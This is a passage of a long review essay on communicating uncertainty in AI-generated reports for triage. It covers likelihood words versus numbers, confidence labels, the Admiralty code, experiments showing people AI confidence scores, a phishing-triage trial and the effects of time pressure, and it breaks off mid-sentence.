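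By contrast, Joslyn (2021) concludes in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that numerical estimates help a broad range of people, whatever their education. Both findings may be right, because the road-salting game had no story to distract people. Reports written by a language model nearly always contain a story, and a fluent account of a false claim may persuade some readers despite a low estimate beside it.

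### The case for words

Words are easier to produce than numbers and feel more natural to most writers. Mandel and Irwin accept that they can't recommend against words where ease matters more than clarity. That ease helps a human analyst more than a program that already computes a score. According to a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, readers tend to want numbers, particularly for important decisions. Dhami and Mandel also reject the common belief that words are especially helpful to people who are bad with numbers.

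False precision is a more serious worry when a machine makes the estimate. The model that chose the geometry problems solved only 18 per cent of the ones it gave itself a 70 to 79 per cent chance of solving. "Likely" would also have been wrong, but it would not have looked like a measurement. Until someone has checked a program's scores against outcomes, a few ranked words may mislead readers less than percentages. Such words may also be enough for sorting, which only requires putting the reports in the right order.

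A single word may be quicker to take in than a range, which would matter to someone with 120 reports and one hour. Readers in these experiments were not under time pressure, so the results can't show whether any time saved would make up for the loss of clarity.

A queue can also show both a word and a number. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried printing a score out of ten beside its likelihood words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who promoted the change, reported that analysts resisted at first, particularly over percentages, because numbers might look scientifically calculated. They got used to the scores, and Barnes found that the scores made people pay more attention to the judgements.

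## Experiments on confidence as a second label

Putting a number beside "likely" doesn't tell readers how good the evidence is. A confidence label can, but only if readers can use both labels without mixing them up. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this could have meant a 90 per cent chance, or perhaps a 60 per cent chance with most analysts agreeing that the claim was probably true. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

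### Three things that "confidence" can mean

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that even intelligence agencies' definitions of confidence mix three things. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how far a judgement rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions. For example, a doctor may tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely either because few people have it or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. The probability could be the same in both cases, but only the tests are evidence about this patient.

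Confidence can also reflect the range of reasonable opinion, or how far informed people could disagree. The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 per cent. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 per cent because his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Opinions can also differ widely when the evidence is good. Climate scientists run detailed simulations, yet different models can give substantially different results.

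The last is responsiveness to new information, or how much further work would change the estimate. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 relies heavily on speculation and allows much disagreement. But more study would probably not change it much, so confidence in it is high by this measure.

Responsiveness matters most for triage, because a report with a shaky estimate may be worth reading early if a quick check could settle it. But Friedman and Zeckhauser stress that responsiveness depends on the time and resources available. An estimate that four minutes of checking would leave unchanged might change a lot after a day's work. A "low confidence" label that doesn't account for how long the reader has therefore can't show whether checking is worthwhile.

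### Low confidence as a reason not to act

In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden was sure that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. He therefore gave Bush that judgement with "low confidence". By Hayden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Bush said that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat. The low confidence made a strike very hard to justify, and Bush decided not to attack.

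The label was probably not the only reason. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk, and they still had ways to learn more. Israel destroyed the site later that year. When President Obama approved the raid on Abbottabad in 2011, his analysts were less certain, had less reliable evidence and disagreed more. But they had run out of ways to improve the estimate, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave.

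Bush was deciding whether to attack, and low confidence is a better reason not to bomb a site than not to look at it again. An analyst with a long queue could easily overlook this difference and skip every report marked "low confidence", including those that a quick check would settle.

### An experiment with 223 officials

Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College to find out whether the three kinds of confidence affect decisions separately. Each participant read about three proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after a warning of a plot. The chance that the intelligence was right was either 60 or 75 per cent for the raid, 80 or 95 per cent for the drone strike, and 10 or 25 per cent for the travel restrictions.

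Three more statements followed in random order. One described the analysts' reliable evidence as either little or a large amount, one described their disagreement as either significant or minimal, and one gave their view that further investigation either could or would not substantially change their estimate. The experimenters varied each statement separately. Officials then rated four responses on seven-point scales. The table uses the supporting information for *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* to show how much each change moved the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

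| Change in the briefing | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Action is ethically problematic | Action is hard to defend publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25* | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05* | −0.14* |

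Likelihood had the largest effect on approval, almost as large as the three kinds of confidence added together. The reliability of the evidence mattered most for whether officials thought they could defend the action in public. The wish to gather more information, the closest of the four responses to opening a report, depended most on whether the estimate could change (its responsiveness). Responsiveness had a slightly larger effect on that wish than a 15-point difference in likelihood.

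Disagreement among analysts also made officials want more information, but only when the analysts expected their estimate to stay the same. In that case, the average rating was 5.0 with significant disagreement and 4.3 with little. When the estimate could change, the averages were 5.3 and 5.2. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to combine the two kinds of information. It seems less sensible for somebody with an hour for 120 reports, who would waste time on disputes that no quick check can resolve. However, officials may have taken the disagreement as a sign that the analysts were wrong to expect no change.

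The officials thus used likelihood and confidence together without being told how. But they read a full sentence about each kind of confidence, not a single word such as "low", and they considered one proposal at a time. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against treating the effects as estimates of what would happen in real decisions, which involve many other pressures.

### Whether people can rate the three separately

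Separate labels for the three kinds of confidence would be useless if the people or programs writing reports couldn't tell them apart. In June 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people online, most of them with little interest in politics. Each estimated the chances of ten events, such as Hillary Clinton winning that year's presidential election. For every estimate, they also rated how much reliable information they had, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much their answer could change with further study.

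Participants gave all three ideas the same rating only 17 per cent of the time. In a quarter of cases, the ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. The differences also followed a pattern. On Clinton's chances, for example, people tended to rate the evidence as unusually good and the estimate as unusually stable, but also saw unusually wide room for disagreement. This suggests that people without training can distinguish the three ideas. It doesn't show that their ratings were right, because the researchers did not check whether estimates rated as stable changed less after further study.

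The ratings were also related to likelihood. When the other two confidence ratings were equal, the reliability rating was about one point higher at certainty than at an even chance. Some connection is to be expected, because good evidence often makes people more certain. Similarly, Manger and van der Weide, in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), found that assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces were less rigorous when they gave a fifty-fifty chance. In practice, an even chance may often mean that the writer doesn't know, although it can be a well-founded estimate, as with a fair coin.

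### What readers make of a single confidence word

Readers have more trouble when the second label is only a word. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran one experiment with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and another with 624. Among other things, they examined what probability ranges people inferred from confidence terms.

In the experiments, confidence terms shifted the position of people's probability ranges more than they changed the width. Analysts and non-analysts both treated confidence partly as a statement about likelihood. In principle, a confidence term should change the width of the range but not its centre. If "likely" means about 70 per cent, high confidence might narrow the range to between 65 and 75, and low confidence might widen it to between 50 and 90.

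This could make a reader count the same weakness twice. The 30 per cent chance the program gave the payroll report already reflects the poor evidence for it. An analyst who sees "low confidence" and then treats the chance as 15 per cent puts the report further down the queue than its likelihood justifies.

Most of the non-analysts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about equally split. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. Their interpretations of the words were also unstable. When other tasks briefly separated the questions about best estimates from those about upper and lower limits, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-analysts gave incoherent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". A confidence term can't easily widen a reader's range for a word if that range already changes within minutes.

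Printing a wider range when confidence is low did not help readers interpret confidence in two experiments by Duke (2023), *Probability and confidence*. The experiments had 275 and 796 participants, who read judgements about three overseas military operations. Some had a table whose ranges depended on the confidence level, and others saw such a range in the text. Both formats helped participants interpret the likelihood words, but they still couldn't correctly use the confidence levels to judge how precise an estimate was or to decide about the operations.

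In a third experiment, with 510 people, participants' approval of the operations matched the confidence level better when Duke also told them where the analyst's uncertainty came from. This may be why the officials at the National War College did well, since their briefings used plain sentences to describe the evidence, the disagreement and the chance of a change. But the two studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared their formats directly.

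Writers of intelligence reports, like readers, confuse likelihood with confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that the writers had confused the two, according to *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018). Even a reader who kept likelihood and confidence apart could have misread such an estimate.

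### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have more experience with another pair of labels, the Admiralty code. It dates from the 1940s and resembles the letters and numbers on the attaché reports that Kent described. The letter grades the source by its record, from A for "completely reliable" to E for "unreliable". The number grades the claim against other information, from 1 for "confirmed by other sources" to 5 for "improbable". F means that nobody can judge the source, and 6 means that nobody can judge the claim. A probably true claim from a fairly reliable source is a C2.

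The US Army's field manual told graders to choose the letter and number independently, but they rarely seem to have done so. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises Baker, McKendry and Mace's study of an army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had a matching pair, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent had the same pair, B2, so the code could do little to help anyone choose what to read first.

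Samet tested 37 army captains who were about to finish a course in military intelligence. In one task, they saw the letter on a report and estimated the probability of each number. Ten captains answered as though the letter and number were unrelated. The other 27 expected the two to match, so that a C would most often go with a 3. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

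It is reasonable to expect the two grades to match, because a source gets an A when its reports usually prove true, and its next report will probably be true as well. But a second grade that nearly always repeats the first takes up space without adding much information. The instruction to grade independently is harder to defend than the expectation of a match.

When the grades conflicted, the captains mostly followed the number. In one task, they had to decide which of two camps an enemy would attack, using one report about each camp. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number in 72 per cent of cases in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. On average, they gave a confirmed claim from an unreliable source about a 75 per cent chance of being true, compared with 38 per cent for an improbable claim from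 a completely reliable source.

The captains disagreed widely about what probabilities the individual grades stood for, with figures for "possibly true" ranging from 40 to 80 per cent. But they ranked the 25 combined grades in much the same order, which is encouraging for triage. The average correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a more even balance between the two grades among 74 British and Canadian analysts and 175 other people. Better letters and better numbers both raised people's ratings of a piece of information. People generally gave the two grades about equal weight when judging how likely the information was to be accurate, but relied more on the letter when judging its trustworthiness. The weight readers give each label may therefore depend on what they are judging. However, the participants saw only the grades, with no report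 attached, and had to answer two questions about the scales correctly before they began.

These findings show that people can take account of two labels, but the Admiralty code's two grades are easier to use together than a likelihood label and a confidence label. Both grades bear on whether the claim is true, so readers should combine them into one judgement. A confidence label describes an estimate that should already reflect the quality of the evidence, so combining it with the likelihood is a mistake. Samet suggested replacing the code with a single probability that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. In the final questionnaire, 21 of the 37 captains also favoured a single scale.

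### The IPCC's paired scales

The IPCC's confidence terms combine ratings of evidence and expert agreement, which correspond roughly to the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three kinds of confidence. If several detailed climate models contradict each other, the evidence may be good but the agreement is low. If a few weak studies all point the same way, the agreement is high but the evidence is poor. Both findings could be labelled "medium confidence", and a reader who sees only that term can't tell whether the evidence or the agreement is low.

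The experiments with IPCC wording in the last section tested only likelihood words, so they leave open whether readers keep likelihood and confidence apart.

### When a second label is worth the risk

A confidence label adds least when the likelihood estimate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. The estimate before a check should equal the average of the estimates the check might produce. If a claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, a check can therefore lower that to 50 per cent or less at most one time in ten. An estimate near 50 per cent can move much further in either direction. In the insurance company's queue, a second label would be most useful on the twenty reports marked "likely" or "unlikely". On the hundred marked "almost no chance", it would usually add little information and take time to read.

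Suppose that a four-minute check can settle five of the ten "likely" reports and five of the ten "unlikely" ones, and that the program marks exactly these ten "low confidence". An analyst who sees only the likelihood labels checks all ten "likely" reports and five of the "unlikely" ones, and confirms 4.25 true reports on average. An analyst who uses both labels well checks only the ten reports that a check can settle, confirms five true ones on average, and has 20 minutes left for other reports. But an analyst who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably false" starts with the ten high-confidence reports, which a check can't settle, then has time only for the five low-confidence "likely" ones, and confirms 3.5 true reports on average.

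In this example, misreading the second label loses as many confirmed reports as using it well gains, not counting the spare time. A real program would also sometimes be wrong about which reports a check could settle, which would reduce the gain. The analysts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments merged likelihood and confidence even though no deadline was mentioned, so putting a bare "low confidence" on each line of a queue seems unlikely to be worthwhile.

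A better label might be a note on what could change the estimate, such as "another server's log could settle this". The war college officials wanted more information after reading a similar statement, which is the response triage requires. Duke's third experiment also supports giving the reason for the uncertainty. Such a note takes longer to read than one word, but the analyst would need it on only a few reports.

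The program could also apply the second judgement itself, moving reports up the queue when a quick check is likely to settle them, so that the reader sees only one ranking. To do that, it needs an estimate of what a check would reveal, which an AI model's confidence score does not provide.

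## Experiments that show people an AI's confidence score

Researchers have long tested whether showing a confidence score beside an AI's answer helps people decide when to follow it. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and AI made together. One reason for such a result, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), is that people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

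In a made-up example, a program judges 100 reports true or false. It gives 50 of its verdicts a score of 90 per cent and the other 50 a score of 60 per cent, and its verdicts are right that often. A person working alone gets 80 per cent of the first group right and 55 per cent of the second. If the person always follows the program, they get 75 verdicts right on average. If they use their own judgment whenever the score is low, they get 72.5 right, because they are less accurate than the program on those reports too.

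Triage is more promising because the reader can look for more evidence. If the reader has time to check 50 reports, and each check gives the correct verdict, checking the 50 low-scoring ones results in 95 correct verdicts, compared with 87.5 for a random 50. However, most experiments with confidence scores test whether people accept an answer, and few test which answers they choose to check.

### Learning what a score is worth

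People who see how an AI's answers turn out can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the AI's answers, which were right half the time.

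Each participant did this 50 times with one of four kinds of score. The table shows typical scores for right and wrong answers, and the share of correct judgements in the first and last ten trials.

| Kind of score | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
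| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People shown the overconfident score accepted 62 per cent of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19 per cent by the end. Within 50 trials, they did as well as people shown the ordinary score. The reversed score, where a high number meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of that group still judged no more than 60 per cent of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of people in the other groups.

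Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how accurate a person believes the AI to be:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the score

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. The number b measures a person's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly their belief follows the score. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong the belief was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so a typical participant took a score of 50 per cent to mean that the AI was right about 65 per cent of the time. By the end, successful learners in the reversed group had an average w of −2.15, so they trusted the AI less when its score was higher. The others in that group had a w close to zero, which suggests that they had stopped relying on the score but never learned to interpret it in reverse.

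Of the three faulty scores, only the reversed one would put a queue in the wrong order, and people had the most trouble learning to correct for it.

The experiment made learning easy because the confidence scores for right and wrong answers were far apart. Their d′, which measures this separation, was 4, compared with about 1.7 for the chemical-plant detector, and somebody who used the scores perfectly would have been correct 97 per cent of the time. Real labels separate true reports from false ones much less clearly, so readers learn less from each outcome.

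Participants also got feedback on every answer, whereas analysts doing triage get none on reports that nobody opens. If only half of the insurance analyst's "likely" reports prove true instead of 70 per cent, the analyst will probably notice within a week or two and can learn to trust the top tier less. But if the unread bottom tier holds more true reports than its "almost no chance" label implies, the analyst will not notice, so experience cannot correct too much trust in that label.

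### Whether better calibration changes what people do

If people adjust to badly calibrated scores, correcting the scores for them may make little difference. Nizri and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, 150 people saw a program's estimate of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the program's estimate of the chance of repayment and could then change their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and saw the outcome of each.

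Some participants saw the program's original probabilities, and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration cut the program's expected calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. Yet people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the original ones, and reported trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

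The original probabilities were off by only a few points on average, so calibration had little to improve. The result might be different for a program like the one that chose the geometry problems, whose stated probabilities were about 51 points too high.

Nizri and colleagues got a larger effect by also moving the calibrated probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. To compensate, the researchers showed an 80 per cent chance as more than 90 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as about 13 per cent. In both tasks, people's ratings then followed the program significantly more closely than with calibration alone.

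People followed the program more closely, but the study did not report whether they made better decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence led people to more accurate final decisions. This could happen if people normally give good advice too little weight. But exaggerated scores also make the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and analysts can't use them when they need a true probability to decide whether to act.

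### Clinicians and breast scans

Specialists also respond to confidence scores, at least to low ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw an AI's suggestions, and in later rounds also saw its probability for each diagnosis. The AI was right 81 per cent of the time in its developers' tests. The researchers classed its confidence as high if its highest probability was at least 90 per cent, and as low otherwise.

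Low scores reduced the clinicians' agreement with the AI by 0.19 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.16, compared with showing no score. The clinicians also took longer to reach a diagnosis when the score was low. High scores had no significant effect on agreement, trust or time, but the clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate with them, which the researchers attribute to overreliance.

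That last finding is doubtful. Accuracy was 8.7 points lower with low scores, yet the published analysis reports this drop as not statistically significant and the drop of 1.5 points as significant. The two significance values may have been swapped. If high scores had caused overreliance, agreement should also have risen, but it did not rise significantly.

The scores also came from the AI itself, so the low ones probably accompanied harder images, which might have made clinicians hesitate even without a score. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the comparison. A designer would want the slower, more sceptical response to low scores when clinicians have time to spare, but when there is a queue, it leaves less time for other cases.

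### How the AI's confidence affects people's own

Scores can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80 per cent of its questions, with an average confidence of just over 80 per cent. Participants working alone were right about 64 per cent of the time.

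Once people saw the AI's scores, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. Most became more confident, although they were no more accurate. Part of the change remained in the last 40 questions, which they answered without the AI. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

This made people's confidence less predictive of their ability. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17, but in the second and third stages the correlation was close to zero. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's worsened their calibration. Among people the AI advised, those with poorer calibration more often failed to adopt its correct answers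 and were less accurate overall.

The drift was weaker when people got immediate feedback on each answer, and no significant drift remained once they worked without the AI. Analysts seldom get such feedback, so the drift may be stronger in a real queue. An analyst who has spent weeks reading "95%" beside alerts might stop checking a report sooner than its evidence warrants.

The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so people may have grown more confident simply through practice. Some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which is consistent with moving towards its level. But unusually high ratings also tend to fall when people rate themselves again, even without an AI.

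### Words, percentages, colours and hedges

The form of a score may matter less than whether people look at it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with a confidence word, a percentage, a bubble, information about sources, wording that reflected the sources and the confidence, or nothing extra. The additions had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical about medical answers whatever the format. The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show whether any format led people to check the answers that needed checking.

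In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what an AI's confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they check answers at least some of the time. They mainly do this by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources, and less often by using the AI's stated confidence.

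People also preferred evidence to scores in an experiment closer to triage. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people had up to five minutes to consider each of eight claims, such as one about the energy that windmills produce. An AI called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and people could open two documents of evidence. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

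Participants used the AI's verdict 63 per cent of the time when its certainty was above 50 per cent, and 47 per cent of the time when it was below. The certainty score seems to have shifted their choices by 16 percentage points, even though it was no help in this task, because the researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants used correct verdicts 73 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 36 per cent of the time, a much larger gap, so they could tell the two apart fairly well by other means. They most often said that they had used the evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. With only eight claims, differences between the claims could account for part of either gap.

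*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an unwelcome effect of colour. In the experiment, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from an older language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. A second saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

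The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because they took the words without highlighting as verified. The whole-answer score and the step-by-step scores did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the step-by-step scores also searched the web and opened the supplied links less often, so they seem to have used the extra detail in place of checking. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. The three displays calculated uncertainty in different ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the colours.

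First-person hedges have mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers without making them more accurate. A hedge helps in triage only if it appears mostly on reports that are false or need checking. If a program hedges everywhere, people may doubt every report more.

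### Scores compared with explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that compared probabilities with explanations. In the first comparison, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. People without an AI got about 25 per cent right. Those who saw an AI's answer got between 54 and 61 per cent right, depending on what accompanied it. Accuracy was highest when people saw the AI's probability for each option, but the differences between the four kinds of help were not significant.

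In the second comparison, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60 per cent of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when the AI was right | Corrected when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Language model's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

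People who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its errors than people who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers, so they gained nothing overall. They would have done better by always following the AI. The language model's explanations helped much more. Unlike a number, a written argument lets a careful reader see where the logic fails. But people who saw these explanations corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's errors in the visual puzzles, where the words were probably harder to check against the picture. These figures are imprecise because each group had only 20 people.

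The probabilities in the visual puzzles did contain useful information that people had missed. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. It would have prevented most rejections of the AI's right answers, but corrected slightly fewer of its errors. Because the calculation used answers already collected in the experiment, it may overstate how well the rule would work on new puzzles. It still suggests that a program can sometimes use a score better than the person reading it.

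### When the AI says "safe"

Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an October article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that analysts who saw an AI's verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without the AI. The claim probably comes from a Microsoft trial, reported by Bono (2025) in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, that found miss rates of 46 and 17 per cent.

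Bono asked 167 professional security analysts to mark each email in a queue of 25 as malicious or not. Microsoft employees had reported all of the emails as possible phishing. One group worked without AI, on emails in random order. Another group saw an AI's verdict and a short reason for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. This group knew that about 80 per cent of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, so the verdicts worked much like two tiers with known reliability.

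The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two errors to every queue by labeling one attack "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious".

| Email | Analysts' response | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correct verdict | Marked malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, planted "malicious" | Marked malicious | 48% | 54% |
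| Attack, planted "not malicious" | Cleared | 17% | 46% |

The differences are significant only in the second and fourth rows. The reassuring verdicts changed what analysts did much more than the alarming ones did. They helped when the emails were harmless and did harm when the verdict was wrong.

For every 20 emails that the AI called "not malicious", 19 were harmless and one was an attack. Across those 20, analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer harmless emails on average, but missed 0.29 more attacks. Showing the verdicts is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Bono awarded four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so the verdicts were a net benefit under that scoring. They might not be at a company where one successful email could expose the payroll database.

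The headline figure warrants some caution. Each analyst saw only one missed attack of this kind, and Bono had supplied a plausible but false reason along with the false verdict. The attack also came after the emails marked malicious, which may have made it look safer. The AI's real errors might involve subtler attacks, which analysts without AI would also miss more often. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the tool. Still, a label that is right 95 per cent of the time gives people good reason to relax, and these analysts did so even though they knew it was sometimes wrong.

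In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to make things up. One argued that developers should tune the models to miss fewer attacks, even if that means more false alarms. Many were still willing to adopt the tools because of competitive pressure.

Bono's analysts saw a verdict and its average reliability but no separate score for each email, so the trial does not show whether they would have checked an email labeled "not malicious, 60%" more carefully than one labeled "not malicious, 99%". *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment on similar signals with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also proposes varying the confidence indicators that senior and junior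 analysts see while they triage alerts under time pressure.

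## Experiments on what time pressure changes

Researchers use "time pressure" for at least three situations: people have a few seconds for each decision, too many cases for the time available, or another task to do at the same time. The Berlin alarm experiments combined short deadlines with a competing task. The insurance analyst, who has one hour for 120 reports, has too many cases. No single report has a deadline, but each extra minute spent on one leaves less time for the others.

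*How much time to figure out how to get where?* describes a route-planning experiment that separately varied the total time, the waiting time and messages urging people to hurry. Planning took about ten seconds on average, and only the messages shortened it. A countdown may therefore affect people partly by making them feel rushed, which a long queue doesn't necessarily do.

### Two opposed predictions

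Labels may help most when time is short, because an analyst can use them instead of reading every report. An analyst with eight hours can read all 120 reports and find the 12 true ones with or without labels. Following the labels raises the average number found from 6 to 10.8 with four hours, and from 1.5 to 8.5 with one hour.

Labels may also do the most harm when time is short, because readers don't check them. A hurried analyst might open a report marked "almost no chance" and close it without reading the second paragraph, which describes an intruder's login.

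Both predictions could be true. Labels could help people choose which reports to open, yet make them careless with the ones they open. Most of the experiments below test only how people judge a case already in front of them.

### Judging news in a hurry

People judge text less well in a hurry, even without machine advice. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans whether 32 news headlines, half of them false, were true. People with six seconds per headline judged 69.6 per cent correctly, and people with no limit judged 72.7 per cent correctly. Estimated d′, a measure of how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones, was 1.17 with the limit and 1.44 without it. People with the limit were no more inclined to call headlines true. The limit was mild, since people in a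 pilot study typically took 6.9 seconds.

In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in daily life. For two weeks, 110 people used their phones to rate the accuracy of fresh headlines, some of which an AI model had altered to include false information. Sometimes they had only seven seconds to read a headline, but they always had unlimited time to judge it. The reading limit raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and did not significantly change ratings of true ones. The gap between ratings of true and false headlines shrank by about a quarter. Time to think afterwards did not make up for the lost reading time, probably because people had missed the details that showed a headline was false.

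These results suggest that an accurate label has more to add when people are rushed. If a label with a d′ of 1.7 gave evidence independent of the reader's own, the best combination of the two would have a d′ of

√(1.7² + reader's d′²)

For the readers in Sultan's experiment, that would be 2.23 without the time limit and 2.06 with it. The time limit would then lower the figure by 0.17 instead of 0.27. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a program and its reader often rely on the same evidence.

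### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers measured how much weight participants gave the advice:

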